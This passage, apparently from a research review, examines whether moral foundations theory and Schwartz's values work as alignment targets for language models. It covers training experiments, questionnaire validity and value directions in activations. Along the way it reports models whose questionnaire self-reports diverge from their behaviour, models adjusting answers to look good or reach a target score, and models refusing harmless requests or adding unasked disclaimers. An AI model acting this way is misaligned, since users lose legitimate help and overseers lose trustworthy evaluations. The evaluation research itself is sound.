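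For moral foundations, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, report outcomes that don't depend on the theory. They trained small models to find what is morally wrong with a reply and rewrite it. In one method, the model lists the actions in the reply and their consequences, connects these to moral foundations, and then revises the reply. A simpler method looks only for offensive words. The tests covered toxic language, social bias and harmful replies obtained by "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training).

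The table shows the share of jailbroken replies that each method made harmless, as judged by GPT.

| Model | Fine-tuning without reasoning steps | Offensive words | Moral foundations | Both methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 60.5% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3B | 88.3% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 88.9% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 94.4% |

The foundations method did well, but in two of the models it beat the offensive-words method by only one or two percentage points. In the third, it just equalled fine-tuning without reasoning steps. On toxic language, the offensive-words method worked better. The bias results are hard to use because Chen and colleagues write that the foundations method did best, but the offensive-words method has the higher scores in their table.

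Better performance also doesn't show that the foundations themselves helped, because the method also has the model reason about actions and consequences. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's predicted foundations with the correct ones, which raised its score on moral judgements from 0.656 to 0.676. They did not try random foundations because, they argued, every foundation may be relevant to a situation and the dataset labels only the most relevant. If so, it is unclear how much information a foundation label adds.

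### Swapping the list

A more direct test is to compare Schwartz's values with a different list under the same reward. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, made this comparison with a list derived from text written by language models. They scored 33 models, each under 21 prompts, on many specific values and reduced the results to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

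They then used each list in turn to train models with BaseAlign, the distance-reward method that Yao and colleagues built on their Value FULCRA data. They set the target for each value from human preference data, choosing the number closest to the scores of preferred answers and furthest from those of rejected ones. They then measured the trained models' helpfulness and harmlessness, which are on neither list.

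| List and evaluator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten values, original evaluator | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz's ten values, general evaluator | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| Five new factors, general evaluator | −1.26 | 2.16 |

Ye and colleagues present the new list as the best, but they call its harmlessness score the "lowest", so it is unclear whether higher or lower scores are better. Changing the list affected the scores about as much as changing only the evaluator, the program that applies the list. Changing the list moved harmlessness by 0.14 and helpfulness by 0.03, while changing the evaluator moved them by 0.12 and 0.02.

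The small difference is surprising because the two lists fit the models' text very differently. In confirmatory factor analysis, the comparative fit index was 0.23 for Schwartz's ten values and 0.68 for the five factors. Both fits are poor, but Schwartz's was especially poor, and training with his list still produced a model about as helpful as training with the five factors did. Perhaps the helpfulness came mostly from the preference data, and either list could carry enough of that information to the model.

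Ye and colleagues changed the number of values, their content and their origin all at once, so their comparison can't show how much Schwartz's theory contributed. None of the experiments described here used a scrambled list of values as a control. A developer could run that control with the specific items behind the Value FULCRA labels, such as privacy and family security. One reward would group the items into Schwartz's ten values, and another would assign them at random to ten groups of the same sizes. A third would use a rival theory with ten labels. The texts, labeller and preference data would stay the same. Each version would need several training runs, because differences as small as those Ye and colleagues found could be due to chance. People who didn't know which list was used to train each model would compare the answers, and the developer would also test the models' accuracy, safety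 and conduct in long tasks.

If the scrambled list did as well as Schwartz's, his grouping of the items would add nothing to training. If it did worse, that might simply be because coherent labels work better than mixed ones, since nearly every scrambled label would mix several constructs. The result would support Schwartz's theory in particular only if his list also beat the rival.

The same set-up could test the predictions about flawed lists by duplicating one label, deleting another and merging two others. Small versions need not take much computing time, since each of Nie and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

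## Giving human value questionnaires to language models

The easiest way to check whether training has changed a model's values is to give the model the questionnaire that came with the theory. The items, scoring rules and thousands of people's scores for comparison already exist. Researchers have given models the MFQ, the PVQ and various personality tests. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, note that personality scores now inform claims about AI governance. There is already reason for caution, because in Nie and colleagues' experiments, models' survey ratings changed far more than their behaviour did.

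The researcher gives the model the questionnaire's instructions, one item and the numbered answer options, and asks for a number. A program extracts the number from the reply, and the researcher averages the numbers for each value, just as for a person's answers. Careful researchers start a new conversation for every item so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

All this assumes that a test validated on people measures the same thing in a model. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the questionnaire itself, so a new kind of respondent requires new evidence. On one account that Lin uses, a measure is valid only if the respondent has the quality in question and differences in that quality cause differences in the score. A person who strongly agrees with the MFQ item "I am proud of my country's history"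 presumably has some feeling about their country. A model has no country, and its answer might depend on how people in its training text talk about theirs, what its developers rewarded, or where the option appeared in the list.

This problem is separate from any weakness in the theory. The PVQ could measure nothing in a chatbot even if Schwartz's circle were accurate for people everywhere, so its failure in chatbots would not be evidence against his account of people. A developer can also take a target from a theory without using its questionnaire to evaluate the model.

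### Three questionnaires and 17 models

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested the assumption directly. They gave 17 models the MFQ, along with one questionnaire on sexism and another on racism, and repeated each questionnaire so that every model took it five times. The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now outdated. Jung and colleagues then reworded every item while trying to keep its meaning, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. They also recruited 150 Americans to answer the original and reworded items, and kept the answers of the 144 who passed the attention checks.

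The table shows the share of answers that stayed exactly the same, averaged over the 17 models.

| Questionnaire | After rewording | After reversing the options |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 57% | 65% |
| Racism | 62% | 62% |
| MFQ | 63% | 58% |

Jung and colleagues call the models' reliability satisfactory when the wording changes and low when the answer options are reversed, although the averages are nearly the same. They judged the two by different standards. For rewording, they compared the models with people, who also change some answers, and most models were about as consistent as the human participants. For reversal, the standard was 100% consistency, because earlier research found that the order of options has little effect on people. That is rather strict, since people don't give identical answers every time, and the participants in this study never saw the options reversed.

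The reversal problem is still real for many models. Most models kept at least 75% of their answers when only the punctuation changed, so random variation can't explain all of the drop after reversal. The drop also varied by model. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers after reversal and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%.

Suppose a model always picks the second option in the list. On the MFQ's agreement scale from 0 to 5, that option is "moderately disagree" (1) in the original order and "moderately agree" (4) in the reversed order. A researcher who averages the scores from the two orders gets 2.5 for every foundation. The model's answers contain no information about morality, even though the average looks like a moderate moral outlook.

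#### Correlations between the tests

Next, Jung and colleagues checked three correlations they expected from studies of people. Across models, the rank correlation was 0.53 between sexism and racism scores, 0.43 between authority and "benevolent" sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection), and −0.28 between fairness and hostile sexism. All three were in the expected direction, which they count as a success.

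It is a modest one, because with 17 models a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.49 to be statistically significant, and only the first does. Several of the models belong to the same families, so they aren't 17 independent cases. Models whose developers trained them to reject offensive statements will score low on both sexism and racism, regardless of their other characteristics. *MOSAIC* (2026), which tested models with the MFQ's successor and other instruments, reports correlation patterns that were systematically inconsistent with those found in people.

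#### Scores and behaviour

In their most important test, Jung and colleagues compared the models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour. They had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires had ecological validity, models with higher scores should have shown more of the matching behaviour. The correlations were at best weakly positive for all three questionnaires, and they were moderately to strongly negative for sexism and racism.

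On racism, the larger models in a family tended to score better on the questionnaire but behave worse, so a developer who relied on the questionnaire would have picked the wrong models. The behavioural test compared the quality of the neighbourhoods that models recommended to white and Black users, using an index of income, rent, unemployment and similar indicators. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 2.66 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Gemma 3 1B had almost no gap (0.01), perhaps because it had too little information about the neighbourhoods to discriminate.

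The way Jung and colleagues scored the letters makes the sexism result less trustworthy. They counted words from lists of male and female stereotypes, and the female list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Letters about women therefore look stereotyped partly because English uses "her" for both "him" and "his".

For morality, GPT-4o classified each piece of advice by whether it favoured the foundation at stake. An earlier version of the paper gives the results for 12 models. A score of 0.56 for care means the advice favoured care in 56% of the care dilemmas. The last column gives the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models as a number of dilemmas.

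| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average score | Lowest and highest | Gap in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 43 | 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 5 |
| Care | 37 | 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.64 | 7 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.57 | 8 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.45 | 6 |
| Authority | 60 | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.34 | 7 |

(One authority score appears as .026, which must be a misprint for 0.26.)

The models' advice hardly differed. The most and least loyal models were only about six dilemmas apart, and some of that gap may be labeling error, since GPT-4o's judgments disagreed with human labels on 12% of the answers that two of the researchers checked. With so little real variation to predict, even a good questionnaire might correlate weakly with the advice.

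Some of the dilemmas also may not measure their foundation well. In one, a gentle family dog has bitten a child, and advice to keep the dog alive lowers the score for care. But the MFQ measures care partly by agreement with "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal". A model that applied this item consistently would score lower on care in the dilemma. The finding that the MFQ doesn't predict moral advice is therefore weaker than the finding about racism, where the models' behaviour varied a lot.

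### What counts as a sample

Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because it requires a sample of individuals and nobody has settled what counts as an individual when the respondents are models.

Factor analysis relies on respondents who differ in their level of the construct. If a single model answers the questionnaire a thousand times, that level never changes, so the answers vary only because of random error and any habits of answering that carry over from item to item.

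There are too few different models to treat each one as an individual. If two items correlate at 0.30 across 25 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.62, and a 240-item questionnaire has 28,680 such correlations. Models that share training data or a developer also aren't independent.

Researchers can create as many respondents as they like by giving a model personas. The prompt tells the model to answer as a retired teacher from Ohio, then as a student from Lagos. Because the researcher has chosen how the respondents vary, the correlations show what the model has learned about people. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen) gave 14 models 272 real people's answers to one psychological scale and had them predict the same people's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between scales but exaggerated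 them, even after a correction for measurement error. These predictions are impressive, but they are little evidence of the models' own values.

Given these difficulties, it isn't surprising that the results conflict. Jung and colleagues cite two studies of personality tests, led by Sanne Peereboom and Tom Sühr, where the factors in models' answers were arbitrary and didn't match those in people's. Münker's *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* compared six models with people on a questionnaire about styles of humour, and its four constructs didn't emerge from any model's answers. Jung and colleagues also cite a study using random personas that found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. *AI Psychometrics* reports that four older models generally met all the validity criteria on a questionnaire about accepting new technology. This success may not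 carry over to values, because the link between finding software useful and intending to use it is narrower than a person's moral outlook and easier to learn from text.

The closest evidence on values comes from Ye and colleagues, who found that Schwartz's ten values were a poor fit for text written by models. The studies show that a developer can't assume the human structure holds for models and read a model's scores as if each scale measured one thing. It would be premature, though, to conclude that models have no value structure.

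### Answers that sound good

People often adjust their questionnaire answers to look better, which psychologists call social desirability bias. The bias is stronger in chatbots, because their developers trained them to give answers that people approve of. Jung and colleagues suggest that statements like "Women are too easily offended", from the sexism questionnaire, trigger responses learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

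Value questionnaires are especially vulnerable to this bias because most of their items describe things that nearly everyone likes. If a model rates every attractive item near the top, its answers will look consistent. Lin warns that this can produce a high Cronbach's alpha and one general factor of agreeableness where the theory expects several factors. The high reliability would then result from the bias.

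*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* compares models' ratings on two versions of the PVQ and two personality tests with the probability that the same models would give value-laden replies to real users' questions. The resulting profiles differed substantially, and the questionnaire answers seemed to reflect desired behaviour more than stable traits.

Models may also recognize the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) checked whether models had memorized the items of four questionnaires, including the PVQ and the MFQ, whether they could apply the scoring rules, and whether they could adjust their answers to reach a particular score. Most of the models showed signs of contamination. This doesn't prove that a model with a high benevolence score adjusted its answers to get it, but a developer can't rule that out. New wording,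 like that of Jung and colleagues, avoids memorized items, but a model can still predict which answers will look good.

### How stable is a model's culture?

Much of the work on culture described earlier gives models survey questions and uses their answers to place them on a map of countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind this practice on five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

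They first tested whether the models' answers were stable, using 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either a number or the text of the chosen option. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Khan and colleagues also looked for values in behaviour. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist, and the five models rated both versions. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Some of these prompt changes are relevant to the rating, though. A hiring manager and an applicant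 could reasonably want different things from a letter, and a person might change her mind after thinking through her reasons.

The next assumption was that a model which matches a culture on some dimensions will match it on others. Khan and colleagues had models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on only one or two of the six dimensions agreed with the full grouping hardly better than chance. The same was true of groupings based on real people's answers. This is a good reason not to judge a model's culture from one dimension, but the weak agreement has more to do with Hofstede's dimensions than with models.

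Finally, they tried to use prompts to make models answer like people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the distance between models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. A prompt optimized on examples of real answers cut the ratio to 1.94. Part of the distance may arise because national figures average many people's answers and so tend towards the middle of the scale, while a model picks one option per question. A single citizen's answers would also be some distance from her country's average.

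Khan and colleagues ended by showing how much one answer option can matter. In an earlier study, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that the model valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options. When they added a fifth, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. They take this as a sign that the apparent bias depended on the format. The result might also reflect social desirability, because "No preference" is plainly the respectable answer and a person with a real bias would probably choose it too. Neither version of the question shows how the model would treat people of different nationalities in practice.

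A newer study, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), supports the main worry. It tested 12 models on the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. In 49 of the 117 usable model–question pairs, measurement noise was larger than the differences between models. The models still clustered towards Western, self-expressive positions, so the general direction of their lean seems robust, but a developer shouldn't rely much on exact coordinates to compare two models.

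### A questionnaire designed for models

Perhaps questionnaires fail because they ask about human traits. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Factor analysis of the answers produced five factors, and he kept the 100 items that measured them best.

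By the usual internal standards, the questionnaire did very well. Every factor had an alpha of at least 0.93, and the factors came out almost identical in the two halves of the data. (The five-factor model fit badly in confirmatory tests, with a CFI of 0.65 at best, so Contreras relied on the factors recurring.)

He then collected 2,500 answers that the same models gave to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the five factors, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

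| Factor | What a high score means | Questionnaire and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
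| **Average** | | **0.09** | **0.51** |

The questionnaires failed most clearly on guardedness. People and AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' own answers didn't predict those judgments. Based on its answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Even the verbosity scores didn't predict how many words a model wrote (0.12).

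With only 25 models, the results for single factors are uncertain. The interval for responsiveness runs from −0.21 to 0.46, so a moderate relation remains possible. The average is better established, with an upper limit of 0.18. Noise in the human ratings weakens all the correlations, but after Contreras corrected for it, four of the five were still between −0.18 and 0.26.

For responsiveness, the questionnaire scores matched the AI judges' ratings better (0.53) than people's ratings (0.18). Contreras treats this as only suggestive. If it holds up, a developer who checks a model's questionnaire scores against an AI evaluator could conclude that they are accurate when people would disagree.

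Human constructs are only part of the problem. A questionnaire about models' own habits had excellent reliability but gave researchers almost no information about most of those habits.

### Is the format to blame?

Defenders of value constructs can reasonably reply that the trouble may lie in asking a model to pick a number, a task unlike nearly everything else it does. Jung and colleagues themselves suspect the closed answer format, and recommend adapting the tests before giving up on them. On this view, a model could have something like benevolence that shows in its behavior but not in its ratings.

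Contreras's data give the reply some support. Besides the statements to rate, he wrote short scenarios with four possible responses to measure the same tendencies. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07), so at least one format must be a poor measure of those tendencies.

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, replaced ratings with work. They built 394 simulated environments where a model acts as an agent, meaning that it uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Each of the 4,335 tasks sets two values against each other without mentioning either, and an AI judge scores what the agent does for signs of both. The values come from 28 psychological systems, including moral foundations and the PVQ's values. When Dong and colleagues put the same items to four models as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the models'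 value profiles differed strikingly. (They also offer a theorem, but it says only that the two profiles always match if the model's behaviour has the same distribution in both settings. It takes the experiment to show that they don't.)

In the agent tasks, 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had fairly similar priorities. Among the moral foundations, care or loyalty ranked first for 11 models, and authority or purity ranked last for 10. Among Schwartz's values, security was usually near the top and benevolence near the bottom. The software connecting the model to its tools also affected the results, so a profile may describe the whole system rather than the model alone.

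The format may not be the only problem. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) summarizes work by Shen and colleagues (2025), who compared three ways of measuring a model's values: the probabilities it gives to answer options, the probabilities it gives to whole sentences, and its free-form answers. Small changes to the input affected all three, and the values measured, even from free-form answers, correlated only weakly with the model's behaviour in situations where values were at stake.

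Behaviour can be inconsistent as well. Loyalty was often the top foundation in Dong and colleagues' agent tasks, but models' advice favoured it in only 36% of Jung and colleagues' loyalty dilemmas. The studies used different models and situations, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they raise the possibility that "loyalty" in a model is a label for several unrelated habits.

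A developer could check this by giving the same models several very different tasks for each value. If the tasks ranked the models in a similar order and the questionnaire didn't, the questionnaire would be faulty. If the tasks also ranked the models differently from one another, there would be no single quality for any questionnaire to measure. Contreras's results suggest that the questionnaire is faulty for guardedness, although his tasks were all single requests to a chatbot. Nobody has yet produced similar evidence for benevolence or loyalty.

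## Value structure found inside language models

If a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide, researchers can instead study its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Recent studies of activations report that models organize values much as moral foundations theory or Schwartz's theory predicts. Other studies found a similar organization in what models write. These findings are the best recent evidence for using either theory with language models, but they concern how models handle text about values, whereas both theories are about what motivates people.

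### How researchers extract a direction

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5 7B). To find a "direction" for care, researchers run two sets of texts through the model and subtract one average from the other:

direction for care = average activations on care texts − average activations on comparison texts

Researchers score a new text by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. Suppose a model represented each text with only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) on care texts and (1, 1) on comparison texts. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to a length of one. A new text at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5, so its second number doesn't affect the score.

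A high score means that the text shares whatever distinguished the care texts from the comparison texts, which could be care, topic or style.

### Five foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It started with published one-sentence scenarios for the five original foundations. In one care scenario, a boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. GPT-5 mini wrote more scenarios, until each foundation had over 200. The comparison texts described people breaking social conventions. The paper then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation scored higher than posts with no moral content.

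Seven of the models were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions. All five foundations could be told apart from non-moral text in every base model, so alignment training didn't create the directions. It did change them, but the effect varied between models. The separation for care grew in Llama 3.1 8B, while the separation for all five foundations shrank in Qwen2.5 7B.

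The directions separate moral posts from non-moral ones only modestly, although Yu and colleagues call them "highly separable". The median AUC across the base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. A post about loyalty therefore outscored a non-moral post about 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers reported the layer where the Reddit posts separated best for each model and foundation. In a third of the layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, non-moral posts tended to score higher than moral ones.

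The relations between the foundations fit the theory less well. The theory usually groups care with fairness, and purity with loyalty and authority. Posts about loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models, but purity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Harper and Rhodes's British respondents also barely distinguished loyalty from authority, but they barely distinguished care from fairness either.

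Yu and colleagues argue that their results support several separate moral foundations over Kurt Gray's view that all moral judgement concerns harm. However, they didn't extract a direction for harm, so they can't tell whether the five foundation directions have one in common. In their appendix, they warn against treating the relations between foundations as a direct test of whether moral foundations theory describes human morality.

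### Schwartz's circle in activations

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* looks for Schwartz's ten values in a similar way. The researchers took 26,334 questions from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer them twice, once without instructions and once with a prompt to prioritize a particular value. GPT-4o mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Subtracting the averages gave one direction per value in each condition, and the researchers then computed the axis the two directions shared.

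They then plotted the ten axes in two dimensions. In Qwen2.5 7B, these two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance among the axes. Ten unrelated directions of equal length would give about 22%, so the values differ mainly in two ways. But a high percentage doesn't show that the values form a circle, because two or three tight clumps would also fit well in two dimensions.

To test for the circle, the researchers rotated and rescaled the map to match Schwartz's diagram as closely as possible, then scored the match, with 1 being perfect. They compared this score with those from random directions and from the real map with the values' names shuffled.

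| Model | Compared with the circle | Value axes | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four broad groups | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Four broad groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four broad groups | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ten values | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ten values | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ten values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

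The paper calls the match for the four groups strong, but four points are easy to fit, and random directions already score above 0.5. For the ten values, two of the three models do no better than random directions. They do beat the shuffled names, so the activations contain a trace of Schwartz's order, but the ten values don't form a recognizable circle. Random directions probably score higher than shuffled names because they spread more evenly around the map, as the values do in Schwartz's diagram.

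### Models told what to value

The match is much closer when a prompt tells the model what to value. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power, and added a short description from Schwartz's work. Each model answered the 40-item PVQ 100 times under each of ten such prompts. The researchers correlated the ten values across these simulated people, drew the usual map and compared it with a map based on human studies.

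The models' average scores ranged from 74 to 87 out of 100. The results table labels these scores as correlations, but they measure how closely the two maps match after rotation and rescaling. The match was best when 53% of the simulated people had no value prompt, which was the share of real people in one study who had no single dominant value. Using that share raised the average only from 79 to 83, so the exact mix mattered little.

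Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether values relate to behaviour in models as they do in people. The models answered questions about topics such as donating to charity, helping others and everyday habits. For each model, the researchers correlated its values with these answers and compared the pattern with published human results. Average agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 across models. It was highest for a game about giving money to charity (0.78) and lowest for a scale of helpfulness (0.39), where Llama 3 8B showed no agreement. But the study measured behaviour through the models' answers to questions, and Jung and colleagues found that such answers poorly predict what models do in realistic tasks.

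The simulated people differed mainly in which of the ten prompts they received. The circle therefore shows that a model told to value power also gives high ratings to achievement and low ones to universalism. A developer who prompts for one value will probably get some of the neighbouring values too. The result is evidence of what the models have learned about people, and Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' inner states.

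### Five factors from text that models wrote

A list of values drawn from models' own writing could provide more independent support. Ye and colleagues used a "psycho-lexical" method to derive the five factors they compared with Schwartz's list in training. The method assumes that a large enough vocabulary will include words for the values that matter. Psychologists usually take the words from dictionaries and ask people to rate them, but Ye and colleagues had a program name the values expressed in many thousands of statements by language models. Removing near-synonyms cut the list from 1,183 values to 123.

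Ye and colleagues then asked 693 "subjects" (33 models, each under 21 prompts) for advice on 123 dilemmas, and another model scored the answers for every value. Of the five resulting factors, social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. When they placed the factors on a circle, compatible ones were close together and opposing ones far apart.

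This result seems to support Schwartz's broad oppositions. The contrast between risk-taking and rule-following resembles his contrast between openness and conservation. Risk-taking also contrasts with social responsibility and rule-following together, which resembles his contrast between personal and social values, the part of his theory best supported in people. The result doesn't support his ten categories, and rationality, which covers values such as logic and objectivity, has no counterpart among them.

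However, the study isn't independent of Schwartz. Its vocabulary was new, but 19 of the 21 prompts told the model to desire one of the values in his refined theory, such as "having an exciting life" or obeying all rules and laws, so most of the differences between subjects came from his list. If some subjects are told to seek excitement and others to obey rules, risk-taking and rule-following will probably come out as opposites.

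The circle is also weak evidence because it has only five points. Five factors give ten correlations, and without further restrictions, the statistical model behind the circle has at least ten quantities to adjust: four angles, a noise term for each factor and at least one number for how quickly correlations fall with distance. The model can therefore fit many patterns of correlation that don't come from a circle.

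Broad categories did better than narrow ones here too. Schwartz's four higher-order groups had a comparative fit index of 0.56, much closer to the index for the five new factors than to the one for his ten values. By RMSEA, where lower is better, the new factors fit slightly worse (0.12) than either version of Schwartz's list (0.10 and 0.11). The four groups correctly predicted which of two models was safer 81% of the time, the ten values 74%, and the new factors 87%, though the margins of error overlap.

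### Would other labels work as well?

Researchers choose the labels before they extract a direction, so finding five directions doesn't show that five is the right number. A model represents each text with thousands of numbers, so when there are only a few hundred texts, some direction will separate almost any two sets of them, even sets chosen at random. Separating the original examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction tracks anything meaningful. Yu and colleagues tested their directions on Reddit posts they hadn't used to build them. They found a small separation, which is evidence that the directions track something human annotators also notice.

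A direction may reflect who is in a scenario rather than the foundation itself. For scenarios about emotional harm, GPT-5 mini's instructions were to use strangers and avoid family, close friends and people in authority, whereas scenarios about authority usually need a boss or a teacher. Yu and colleagues' checks rule out the scenarios' length and emotional tone as explanations, but they don't rule out this difference in characters.

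A label can also be easy to read from activations that have little influence on the model's answers. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, classifiers trained on the activations recognized values with an F1 of about 0.95, but adding their directions to the model changed its answers less than adding the difference between average activations did.

A better test would repeat the procedure with alternatives to the five foundations, such as Curry's seven forms of cooperation, a single direction for harm, and an arbitrary list of five categories. People who knew none of the theories would judge which wrongs resemble each other. If the foundations predicted these judgements better than the alternatives did, that would support the theory. If the arbitrary list predicted the judgements equally well, the directions would be a product of the method.

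### Did the models learn the theories from their training data?

The web has many articles about both theories, and most models in an earlier test showed signs of having memorized the questionnaires. A model might put benevolence near universalism because psychology textbooks do. Finding the foundations in base models doesn't rule this out, because they learn from the same web pages. Yu and colleagues used new scenarios and ordinary Reddit posts, which keeps a model from recognizing questionnaire items but doesn't remove what it has learned about the theory.

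Some of the results make it less likely that the models simply copied published theories. A model that had learned the textbook version of moral foundations theory should place care near fairness, and purity near loyalty and authority, but most of the 14 models did neither. Activations also matched Schwartz's ten-value circle poorly, whereas a memorized diagram would probably have produced a closer match.

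Copying is a more plausible explanation for the results of Yehudai and colleagues, because their prompts came from Schwartz's descriptions and their test was his questionnaire, the PVQ. In one experiment, they replaced the description with a PVQ that a prompted model had filled in. Average agreement with human patterns of values and behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as before, but Qwen3 235B's score fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Apparently, only some models could work out a person's values from the answers without the description. Even this experiment used material from the theory, since the answers were to Schwartz's own items.

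The cleanest control would be to train two small models on the same text, but with documents about either theory or its questionnaires removed for one of them. This should be affordable, since *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* extracted value directions from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Another option is to train a model on several thousand articles about an invented theory, such as one in which benevolence and universalism are opposites. If the model's directions for those two values moved apart, training on text about a theory would be enough to produce its structure.

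### Similar words and similar motives

Schwartz's circle describes people's priorities, whereas language models learn which words occur in similar contexts. Texts about rules often mention both safety and obedience, so security and conformity could be close together in a model even if the people who prize one don't prize the other.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that topic matters. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the models' activations into many narrow features, then inspected those closest to each foundation's direction. One authority feature responded to job titles containing "assistant", as in "assistant professor", and one care feature responded to descriptions of low-calorie food. These topics are loosely associated with the vocabulary of authority and care, but neither involves a moral concern.

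Word similarity is also a problem for the five factors. The same program scored every answer for all 123 values, so the scores for "equity" and "equality" may correlate partly because the program treats the words as near-synonyms. That would help explain why social responsibility, the factor that contains both, has an alpha of 0.96.

The value directions reflect more than English vocabulary, because adding directions extracted from English text also changed models' answers in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. They may still reflect topic, though, since a sentence keeps its topic when translated. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* also reports that the differences between the prompted and unprompted directions don't form a circle, so the method doesn't produce one automatically. Neither result shows whether the structure comes from values having similar meanings or similar motives.

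An easy first check would be to map Schwartz's ten definitions using a simple program that measures word similarity. If that map matched the circle as well as the activations did, word similarity could explain the match without assuming that the models had learned anything about motives.

For each of the 45 pairs that ten values make, researchers could record how similar the definitions are, how strongly people's priorities correlate and how close the model's directions for the two values are. The most informative pairs are those such as security and power, which can fit the same sentence but tend to appeal to different people. If the correlations between people's priorities still predicted how close the directions are after accounting for the definitions, the models would have learned something about human motives from text.

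That would still be knowledge about people. To find out whether a model's own behavior has the same structure, researchers would have to train it towards one value and see whether it then acted less on the opposing value in realistic tasks that mention neither.

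## Whether a target needs a true theory, and what can replace one

A developer could dismiss most of the evidence against these theories because an alignment target sets out how a model should act, while psychology describes how people judge and what they want. "A chatbot should care about its users' welfare" isn't a claim about human psychology, so a failed replication can't refute it. Parents likewise teach honesty without checking whether it forms a separate factor in survey data. On this view, a developer who takes ten values from Schwartz is only borrowing useful words, so it hardly matters whether people's answers fall into seven groups or nineteen.

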